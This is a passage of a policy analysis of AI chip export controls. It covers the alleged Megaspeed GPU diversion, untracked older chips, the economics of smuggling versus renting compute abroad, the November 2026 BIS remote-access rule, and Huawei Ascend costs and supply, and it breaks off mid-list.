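Large orders also attract more attention than small ones. The $120 million order for 2,400 H100s was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by NVIDIA staff, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, though Epoch AI still counts the chips as diverted. By contrast, C4ADS traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025 that were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of about $270,000 each. Shipments this small may be too slow for an evader who needs thousands of chips in one place.

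### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

Megaspeed is a real business that runs data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out chips to customers including the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Such rentals are generally legal. The company began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

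Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, since its founding. Thairath Online attributes that figure to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, NVIDIA had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The dispute is about the gap between these counts, which leaves about 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for.

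A gap like this can have innocent causes. Some chips may have been in transit, in storage or at a site that NVIDIA had not visited, and the customs records may include some machines twice if Megaspeed moved them between countries. The two counts may also refer to different dates, and a new batch of chips had arrived only the month before the report.

The figures for Blackwell chips are more worrying, but they don't quite fit the others. According to Crypto News Navigator, which relays the same Bloomberg report, more than half of the imports were Blackwells, and most of those had arrived over six months earlier. Yet NVIDIA's teams reportedly saw only a few thousand of them. Half of 136,000 is 68,000, so more than 60,000 Blackwells would be missing, which is more than the whole gap. The visits and the catalogue probably did not cover the same machines at the same time.

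Megaspeed said on 23 December 2025 there was no evidence of illegal transfers, and NVIDIA said that month its own review had found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Jensen Huang later claimed that NVIDIA had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs.

Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 makes that claim harder to rely on. He said under oath that the team NVIDIA sent to Malaysia had found no evidence of diversion. But he also said that some chips were still in boxes and that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let NVIDIA inspect some of them, as Malaysiakini's *Nvidia* reports. NVIDIA's general counsel responded by putting Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list. NVIDIA could have counted every installed GPU correctly and still not known what was in the boxes. Huang conceded that smugglers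 had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China, but said that NVIDIA had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

The no-sell listing dates from June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving large shipments of NVIDIA chips for eight more months. NVIDIA says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

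BIS agents also inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not add it to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until 17 months later, in November 2026. The filing cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips, as quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), which is not a finding that Megaspeed diverted any. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation, but the joint statement of November 2026 announced no charges.

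Malaysia's trade ministry is also investigating, although the prime minister has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country. In November 2026, Megaspeed hired a US law firm to inventory its GPUs, but it has not disclosed how many it owns, according to Tom's Hardware.

To settle the matter, the law firm would have to check serial numbers at all the sites at about the same time, including those of boxed chips, and match them with the import records. In Shanghai, Bloomberg used a serial number and a public warranty database to trace the pledged GB300 rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Gigabyte says it complies with all applicable laws, and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted any hardware to the site. A registry that also listed each rack's first buyer would have let an investigator trace this one from Gigabyte to that buyer.

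## Older chips outside the tracking

A smuggler who moves an untracked chip doesn't need a decoy, so smuggling older chips remains an alternative to substitution as long as enough of them exist and they are still worth running.

### How much of the stock is tracked

Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 GPUs by NVIDIA's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) allows a rough estimate of their share of the world's stock. It puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

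The ownership data don't show where the chips are, since an American company may keep some of its chips abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining 18% was equivalent to 3.6 million H100s at the end of 2025. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world total has grown as fast, it is now around 50 million H100-equivalents, with 9 million outside the two countries.

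The 100,000 tracked GPUs equal 100,000 H100-equivalents if they are all H100s and about 250,000 if they are all B200s. The tracked share is therefore between 1% (100,000 out of 9 million) and 7% (250,000 out of 3.6 million). It would be lower if many of the tracked chips are in the United States, where Lambda, a cloud company and one of the early users NVIDIA names, is based. It would be higher if we left out chips made by Google and others, which NVIDIA's software doesn't cover.

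Counting chips gives a similar answer. NVIDIA had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reported that NVIDIA expected to have sold 20 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs outside China by the end of 2026. NVIDIA probably counted each Blackwell as two, because it claimed 6 million shipments when Epoch AI had 3 million. On Epoch AI's count, the forecast was for 10 million GPUs, and adding the Hoppers makes 14 million. If a fifth of those are outside the United States, Fleet Intelligence covers just under 4% of them.

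### Why the rest are untracked

Some chips are untracked because NVIDIA sold them before anyone was required to track them. The Chip Security Act would apply to chips when they are exported, so it wouldn't normally cover those already abroad unless someone exports them again or Congress says otherwise. The exempt stock is still growing. If the Act takes effect in December 2027 and sales keep growing at the same rate, the exempt stock outside the United States and China will be about 22 million H100-equivalents by then. About 60% of it will be less than a year old.

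Other chips are untracked because their owners don't have to enrol. NVIDIA's new requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, so a university, a bank or a telecoms company can still decline. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, made the same objection to the original opt-in design. Amazon, Microsoft and the other largest cloud and internet companies don't have to enrol either, and they provide about half of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data. They would lose far more from diverting chips than they could gain, so the smaller owners are the greater worry. A tracked chip can also become untracked if a neocloud sells it to one of these smaller owners.

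Hopper chips can report an identity to Fleet Intelligence, but they lack the signed check needed to prove it. NVIDIA's technical post doesn't list the older A100.

| Generation | Runs Fleet Intelligence | Signed identity check in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | No | No |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | No |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

If 18% of the 4 million Hoppers are outside both the United States and China, about 700,000 are there. The number may be nearer 1 million, because older chips are more likely to be abroad. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter citing Epoch AI's data, reports that the United States received 60–63% of new computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, but 78% in the first half of 2026. The number of H100s is hardly growing any more. They accounted for less than 10% of NVIDIA's AI revenue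 by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

### What a used chip is worth

Second-hand prices for 2026 are hard to pin down, but the price of new chips limits what a used one is worth. Leaving out the risk of getting caught, the cost formula gives the most a buyer should pay:

A_max = (C × E × U − R) × L

C is the cost of an H100-equivalent-year on a new chip. For the used chip, E is its capacity, U is the share of time it does useful work, R is its yearly running cost and L is its remaining life in years.

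Running costs depend largely on power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, a B200 about 1,000 and an A100 about 400. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips alone, which brings the totals per chip to about 1.4, 2 and 0.8 kilowatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) supports the H100 figure. It puts xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 Hopper chips, at about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

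ByteDance's planned purchase in Malaysia implies a price of $70,000 for a new B200. If an H100 costs $5,000 a year to run and running costs rise in line with power, a B200 costs about $7,100 a year to run. If the B200 also lasts four years and works 75% of the time, C is about $13,100. A used H100 is then worth about $4,900 per remaining year of use, or $14,600 with three years left. An A100 does about a third as much work as an H100 but uses more than half as much power, so it is worth about $250 per remaining year. Halving the running costs would raise the A100's value to about $1,200 per remaining year.

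These are calculated values, and used chips could sell for more while new ones are scarce. Used chips are also worth more in China. If a smuggled B200 costs twice the lawful price, an H100 with three years left is worth up to about $35,600 there. The $21,000 difference has to cover the cost of moving the chip into China and the smuggler's profit. Lawful sales could shrink that difference, because the case-by-case licensing of H200s also covers weaker chips such as the H100, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains.

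Being untracked has added little to a chip's price so far. It saves the smuggler only the expected loss from letting a tracked chip go silent, which was about $70 to $700 per chip in the earlier examples based on enforcement in 2024 and 2025. Few smugglers would give up a Blackwell for an H100 to save that much. More might if authorities began investigating silent chips quickly.

### Replacing 1,000 Blackwells

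Someone who wants the computing power of 1,000 B200s needs about 2,500 H100s. The B200s and their data centre draw 2 megawatts, and the H100s and theirs draw 3.5. Running the H100s for a year therefore takes an extra 13,100 megawatt-hours, which costs about $1 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. With A100s, the buyer would need about 7,900 chips and an extra 38,000 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $3 million.

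The electricity bill is small next to the $70 million price of the B200s. Rubin chips should use less power for the same work, but even a chip that used none would save only about $1,000 a year for each H100 it replaced. Hosting matters more than electricity. At the $5,000 running cost assumed above, which includes space and cooling, the 2,500 H100s cost about $5.4 million a year more to run than the B200s.

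Using more chips also makes failures more frequent in training, where all the chips have to work on one task. If old and new chips fail equally often, a job spread over 2.5 times as many chips will have 2.5 times as many failures, and older chips may well fail more often. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figures are controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. If 10% of them broke each year, 73% would still work after three years.

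### When old chips stop mattering

Growth in the total stock reduces the exempt chips' share of it faster than wear does. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year after a tracking duty begins, the exempt chips will make up 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three, even if none of them breaks. But smugglers care how many chips they can get, and that number falls only as chips wear out, so a better test is whether the remaining chips are enough for what smugglers want to do.

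For frontier training, the answer will soon be no. Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4, an xAI model released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If it manages 40% of that for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the number of H100s needed is

N = (5 × 10^26) / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000

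Epoch AI also finds that the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth has continued, a leading run in December 2026 needs about 1.4 million H100s, more than all the Hoppers outside the United States and China. The growth of the largest data centres suggests a similar number. Colossus, the largest in September 2024, had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months.

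A Chinese developer can be a serious competitor without matching the leader. A training run a tenth the size of the leader's needs about 140,000 H100s now, but it will need 700,000 by December 2027. By early 2028, even every Hopper outside the two countries would not be enough. Nobody could collect nearly that many, so H100s will probably stop being a serious substitute for frontier training during 2027. If training runs grow only 2.5-fold a year, the full stock of Hoppers would be enough until around the end of 2028.

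The Blackwells will matter for longer. If 22 million H100-equivalents are exempt by December 2027, the same test on the fivefold trend suggests they will matter until early 2030. A later start for the tracking duty would make that date later.

Old chips stay useful much longer for running models, because the work divides into separate jobs that a single server can often handle. An H100 covers its $5,000 running cost as long as an H100-equivalent-year is worth more than about $6,700. If that value starts at $13,100 and falls 20–30% a year, the chip would stop being worth running for a lawful owner between late 2028 and late 2029. In China, where the starting value may be closer to $22,500, the chip could be worth running until 2030 or later, if it still works.

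That estimate could be too high for the most demanding work. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure also includes memory and communication between chips, which have improved a lot in newer hardware, so an H100 has fallen further behind newer chips than its computing power suggests. But Epoch AI also found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Some of that drop comes from better models that also run on old chips, so an H100 that can't run the newest models well may still run good ones cheaply.

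### Bringing old chips in by software

A software update could probably give Hoppers the signed identity check they lack in Fleet Intelligence. Intel's service for checking the identity and state of GPUs supports both the H100 and the B200, so the H100 can already produce signed evidence. The likely obstacle is that the H100 produces it as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects data from the machine's operator, while Fleet Intelligence checks Blackwells outside that mode. An update would cost little per chip compared with replacing hardware, and it would allow timed check-ins that are much harder to fake than a reported serial number.

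Owners may be reluctant to change the firmware, the basic software built into the hardware, on machines that are earning money. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that one Hopper firmware version, used with a particular security mode, can cause a computer to stop detecting its GPU during start-up. It also says that customers using these security features cannot return to version 1.7.1 or earlier once they have installed version 1.8.0 or later. Blocking downgrades would help tracking, since an owner couldn't install the check for an audit and remove it the next day, but it would also make honest owners more cautious about installing the check.

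The main limit is that owners have to install the update. NVIDIA can refuse further sales to owners who don't, which would work on a neocloud that wants Rubin chips next year but not on a front company that has finished buying. An update also can't recover chips that have already gone to China.

The update could still show investigators where to look. If NVIDIA set a deadline and the owners of 95% of the 700,000 to 1 million Hoppers met it, 35,000 to 50,000 chips would remain without the update. Most of those would probably belong to honest owners who had scrapped them or never got round to updating them, so somebody would still have to check in person.

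Owners have to enrol their Blackwells, but the chips don't need a new identity check. About 2 million Blackwells may already be outside the United States and China, with five to seven times the total computing power of the Hoppers outside those two countries.

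## Renting computing power abroad

Location tracking can't stop a Chinese developer from renting chips abroad, because the chips never move. If a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 GPUs to a company in Shenzhen, the GPUs pass every timed check-in and an inspector finds all of them in their racks, even though the user is in China. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence shows how the GPUs are running, but not who the customer is. The useful evidence is in contracts, payments and ownership records. Until November 2026, no US rule expressly restricted this kind of rental.

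### How much Chinese firms rented

As US controls on sales to China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to a legal analysis in the National Law Review (2026). The analysis attributes this to companies building data centres there to supply computing power to China. It says some of the chips were probably diverted, but few companies had a reason to take that risk while renting appeared to be legal.

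A single rental project could be almost as large as the biggest alleged smuggling cases. ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, equivalent to 90,000 H100s, or nearly a fifth of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in 2025. Megaspeed imported even more GPUs, but it is unclear how many served Chinese customers. A total for all Chinese firms is harder to find because Epoch AI's estimate excludes rented chips.

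### Why renting seemed lawful

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips are for a company headquartered in China. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this includes Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. ByteDance therefore couldn't have B200s shipped to a Malaysian subsidiary without a licence. But a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to ByteDance, because the 2023 rule didn't expressly count chips bought to serve a Chinese tenant as "for" that tenant.

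BIS had also given companies reason to think renting was allowed. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 it asked the public how to deal with rented computing, as Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) reported. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its powers to cloud services but has not become law.

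In May 2025, BIS warned suppliers about data centres that train AI models for Chinese companies. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) says BIS called such deals a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Suppliers had to check these customers more carefully, but could still serve ordinary commercial customers.

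### The threshold of about 750 H100s

BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies even though BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides on applications case by case.

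TPP measures a chip's maximum speed. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

TPP of an H100 = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. The National Law Review did the same calculation for newer chips:

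| Chip | TPP per chip | Number needed to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

ByteDance's 36,000 B200s would have a TPP of about 1.3 billion, or 108 times the threshold. The threshold is also less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing, would have let each customer buy in a year without a licence. The government never enforced the rule and has now formally withdrawn it.

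Because TPP measures speed, the threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use at once. A company that rents 757 H100s all year stays below it, while one that rents 1,000 for a week apparently doesn't.

### Linked sites and hidden customers

Splitting a large rental between several buildings doesn't avoid the threshold if the buildings work as one. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), data centres count together when they share resources, balance workloads or copy data "as a unified whole", and a digital link between them is enough.

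The rule also covers indirect customers. Suppose a Singaporean software company rents 2,000 H100s to train a model for a firm in Beijing. The data centre's direct customer isn't restricted, but the computing power is still "for" a restricted company, so the arrangement needs a licence.

BIS therefore expects a chip supplier to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This is stricter than the treatment of a silent chip, where an investigator has to show that the silence indicates a violation.

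The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts renting restricted companies more computing power than the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Suppliers must warn buyers of this at the time of sale, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Much of the old rental business may therefore still be running. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

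There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows its users. It doesn't cover systems that generate new content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. The exception could matter a lot to ByteDance, whose video apps depend on recommendations. GPUs used for recommendations can also train a language model, and a location check could not show which they were being used for.

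### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the chips' use. BIS says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and it can add others. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, probably because the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for a wider group of countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

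Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) lists the required contents, including the product, quantity, date, destination and end users. BIS would then know how many chips should be at a site. Serial numbers are not on the list, so the reports alone would not help an inspector recognise a decoy.

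These licences also affect plain smuggling. A front company in Malaysia used to be able to buy B200s without a licence as long as it hid its Chinese customer. Now it has to apply to BIS first, which gives officials a chance to ask who will use the chips.

### What renting costs

Large rental contracts are rarely public, so the rents below are calculated from the owner's costs. They are not observed market prices for late 2026. For a chip rented all year, the cost formula becomes

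C = 8,760 × r / (E × U)

where r is the hourly rent, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and E and U are capacity and useful time, as before. If U is 75%, each dollar of hourly rent adds $11,680 to the cost of an H100-equivalent-year on an H100. On a B200, which does about 2.5 times as much work, it adds $4,672. An official who has a real quote can multiply it by the relevant figure.

A B200 that sells for $70,000, lasts four years and needs $7,100 a year to run costs its owner $24,600 a year, or $2.81 an hour. Adding 25% for profit, financing and unrented hours brings the rent to $3.51 an hour. To compete, an H100 would have to rent for about $1.40 an hour.

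| Chip | Hourly rent | Cost per H100-equivalent-year | How the rent was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $2.81 | $13,100 | Owner breaks even |
| B200 | $3.51 | $16,400 | Owner's cost plus 25% |
| B200 | $3.81 | $17,800 | Same cost as a B200 smuggled at 1.5 times the lawful price |
| B200 | $4.81 | $22,500 | Same cost as a B200 smuggled at twice the lawful price |
| H100 | $1.40 | $16,400 | Same cost as a B200 at $3.51 |
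| H100 | $2.00 | $23,400 | Roughly the same cost as an H100 smuggled for $50,000 |

Renting a B200 at $3.51 an hour costs 8% to 27% less than smuggling one, and the renter doesn't have to pay for four years of computing power upfront. But if strong demand pushed the rent to $5 an hour, smuggling would be cheaper even if the smuggled chip cost twice the lawful price.

### What a renter gives up

The operator of rented machines knows how much computing power a customer uses and may be able to see the customer's data and models, unless the customer uses confidential computing. Under the new rule, the operator also has to ask who owns the customer and pass the answers to its chip supplier. A secret state programme would probably rather smuggle chips at twice the price than accept this scrutiny.

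The operator can also end the service, and after February it may have to. If a renter has a 20% chance of losing access in a given year, and each loss costs three months' rent, the risk adds 5% to the cost of renting. A developer in the middle of a long training run could lose much more.

This dependence helps export authorities because American suppliers can put pressure on the owners of rented chips, while the US government can't cut off chips that have been smuggled into China. Allowing some rentals gives the US some influence over Chinese developers and reduces their demand for smuggled chips, but it also gives them the computing power that export controls were meant to deny them.

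### The dispute over the rule

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, argues that Chinese firms had exploited this loophole for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). BIS (2026) says the rule treats remote access more like physical shipments, which were already controlled. They have a good point, because a Chinese firm can train the same model on 36,000 B200s in Malaysia as in China. A control that covers only who owns the chips therefore leaves most of the national-security problem unsolved.

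Lawyers who advise the industry object mostly to the rule's cost and uncertainty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that existing contracts may not give data centres the right to the information they now need, and that operators could face interruptions and lost revenue. WilmerHale adds that the threshold is low and that the rule doesn't define "significant" computing power, which existing data centres need a licence to keep providing. These are serious problems for honest operators, but BIS could fix many of them with clearer guidance.

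The more serious objection is that BIS may lack the legal authority for the rule. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports and re-exports of items, as well as transfers within a foreign country. BIS argues that a change from a permitted to a prohibited use counts as a transfer, even if the chip stays in the same rack with the same owner. WilmerHale says that the rule appears to expand BIS's authority to services provided by foreign companies, and points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it such powers.

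BIS also claims that part of the ban isn't new. It reads the 2023 rule as already requiring a licence if a Chinese company remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. WilmerHale notes that BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review treats the claim as a retroactive ban that will surprise many companies in the region.

If someone challenges the rule in court, BIS should be able to defend applying it to a supplier that ships chips knowing that a Chinese tenant will use them, since the shipment is an export. Its case is weakest when a foreign operator takes on a Chinese tenant years after buying the chips. The five-country licences regulate shipments directly, so they would probably survive even if a court rejected the controls on services. BIS could also add remote-access limits to those licences. It did something similar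 in January 2026, when it made screening against unauthorised remote access a condition of certain chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026).

### What Chinese firms can still rent

A Chinese company can still rent up to 757 H100s at a data centre without a licence, provided that other restricted companies don't use up the allowance. On BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, the company also can't rent more than half of the data centre's computing power, so it could use the full allowance only at a site with at least 1,514 H100s. Renting 757 H100s at $1.40 an hour each costs about $9.3 million a year.

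Renting 757 H100s is enough for a university laboratory or a small company, but far too little for frontier training. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would need about 52 years to do the calculations that went into Grok 4. Combining many such rentals in one training run would link the data centres, and together they would exceed the threshold. Running finished models is easier to divide among unlinked data centres, and twenty of them could lawfully provide about 15,000 H100s.

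Data centres in the United States are another gap. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't restrict Chinese companies that rent chips in American data centres, as the National Law Review points out.

Some tenants will hide who owns them. A front company that rents chips has less to lose than one that buys them, because it has no hardware for the authorities to seize and can move to another data centre if the operator evicts it. BIS tried to prevent tenants from hiding their owners by making suppliers check for indirect ownership and control. But those checks depend on the accuracy of the tenant's paperwork, and BIS now has to look for disguised tenants as well as missing chips. A separate rule, which would extend restrictions on blacklisted firms to their affiliates, is suspended until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User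 Controls* (2026).

### When demand returns to physical chips

If BIS refuses a licence, the rule starts to push demand for a single training cluster towards physical chips at 758 H100s. The limit is higher for work that can run in separate places, at 757 H100s for each unlinked data centre willing to take the customer. A company whose needs fall within these limits has little reason to smuggle chips.

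Larger users could rent illegally, but the operator would want compensation for the risk. Suppose an operator secretly rents 1,000 B200s to a Chinese company and would lose $100 million if BIS found out and its suppliers cut it off. If a smuggled B200 costs twice the lawful price, the operator can raise the rent from $3.51 to $4.81 an hour before smuggling becomes cheaper for the company. Over a year, or 8.76 million chip-hours, the increase brings in an extra $11.4 million, enough to offset an 11% yearly chance of losing $100 million. If smuggled B200s cost only 1.5 times the lawful price, the extra rent is $2.6 million, enough to offset a chance of about 3%.

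In this example, BIS would therefore have to catch 3% to 11% of illegal rentals each year to make smuggling the cheaper option. That share could be lower if tenants also worry about privacy and losing access.

A lot of demand could move to smuggled chips. If ByteDance lost access to the equivalent of 90,000 H100s and replaced all of it with smuggled chips, smuggling would rise by about 19% from Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. ByteDance would probably smuggle much less than that, because it could also apply for a licence, use Chinese accelerators or delay some of its work.

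The rule could also increase the supply of chips to smuggle. A Malaysian data centre that loses its Chinese tenants in February will still own the GPUs they used and may still owe money on them. If it can't find other customers, it will be tempted to sell the chips to a buyer in China for up to twice the lawful price. Selling them would be illegal without a licence, and NVIDIA's new requirement should put many of them on Fleet Intelligence. An operator that sold them anyway but wanted to stay in business would have a strong reason to hide that they were gone.

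## Non-US accelerators and licensed sales

A Chinese company that can't rent enough chips abroad can buy Chinese accelerators or, if both governments permit it, American ones. Neither purchase leaves a missing chip that someone has to hide. The cost and supply of these accelerators therefore limit how much anyone should pay for a smuggled chip, which in turn limits how much a smuggler can spend on decoys or transplants.

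### What an Ascend costs

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has three main Ascend products. The 910C was its best chip of 2025. The 950PR and 950DT share a newer processor but have different memory. The 950PR's slower memory suits reading the prompt, the first stage of answering a request. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory for generating the answer and for developing models.

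All three have become more expensive. By September, Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT to over 250,000 yuan, according to a Reuters report carried in The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). *Huawei-Aktie* (2026) gives this as about $37,300 and relays a Bloomberg source's claim that the price was level with that of NVIDIA's B200. But Epoch AI finds that a 950DT does only about half as much work as an H100, while a B200 does about 2.5 times as much as an H100.

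The table applies the cost formula to these prices, with four years of use and 75% useful time. It adds an assumed $10,000 per chip for the server and network. It also uses the H100's running cost of $5,000 a year, which is only a guess for an Ascend.

| Chip | Price of the card | H100-equivalents | Memory | Cost per H100-equivalent-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | $16,400 | 0.8 | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | $19,300 |
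| 950PR | $12,000 | 0.5 | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | $28,000 |
| 950DT | $37,300 | 0.5 | 144 GB, 4 TB/s | $44,900 |

A B200 bought lawfully outside China costs about $13,100 by the same method. Part of the difference is the cost of running more chips. Matching one H100 or H200 takes two 950s, so every extra $1,000 a year in running costs adds about $2,700 to the cost of an H100-equivalent-year.

The 950DT is a better buy for work limited by memory speed rather than calculation, as text generation often is. Its memory is about as fast as an H100's. If we count it as a full H100 for this work, the cost halves to $22,400.

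Cambricon, a Beijing rival, has raised the indicated price of its next chip, the 690, by 20–30% in two months, but The Standard's sources gave no exact figure.

### Leaving CUDA

Most AI developers write their software with CUDA, NVIDIA's programming tools. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind it by Epoch AI's account. If moving a company's software costs M and the company spreads this over N chips, the move adds

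M / (N × E × U × L)

to the cost per H100-equivalent-year. Suppose 50 engineers spend a year on it at $200,000 each, so that M is $10 million. A company with 10,000 950DTs pays an extra $670 or so, while one with 500 pays $13,300. Large buyers can absorb the cost easily, but small ones may prefer smuggled NVIDIA chips for this reason alone.

Lost performance costs a large buyer much more. If weaker software cut the useful time from 75% to 50%, every cost in the table would rise by half, and the 950DT's would reach $67,300.

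The loss is probably greatest in training. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to NVIDIA. Running finished models has gone better. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend and CANN, and Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud offered it within hours of its release in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The Ascend 950 also supports CUDA's style of parallel programming, which should make later moves from CUDA easier. But Huawei counts only 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*.

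### What limits the supply

Huawei relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Large chips are hard to make on SMIC's older machines because a single defect can ruin one. If defects are spread evenly, the yield (the share of good chips) is

Y = e^(−D × S)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and S is the area of the piece of silicon. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% at 800. The same defect rate gives about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre pieces in the 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre ones in the 950. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made them smaller.

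Analysts disagree about how much these yields matter. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* judged SMIC's newest process unsuitable for data-centre chips. But Tom's Hardware says that SMIC makes the 950PR on this process and that Huawei is aiming for 750,000 of them this year. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated in September 2025 that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them.

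A processor also needs memory, and memory is the tighter limit at present. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, dominate the advanced market, and the US has restricted sales to China since December 2024. Chinese firms had built up a stockpile of more than 10 million stacks before then, but Epoch AI expects it to run out this year. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends:

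- 750,000 950PRs, which don't use HBM
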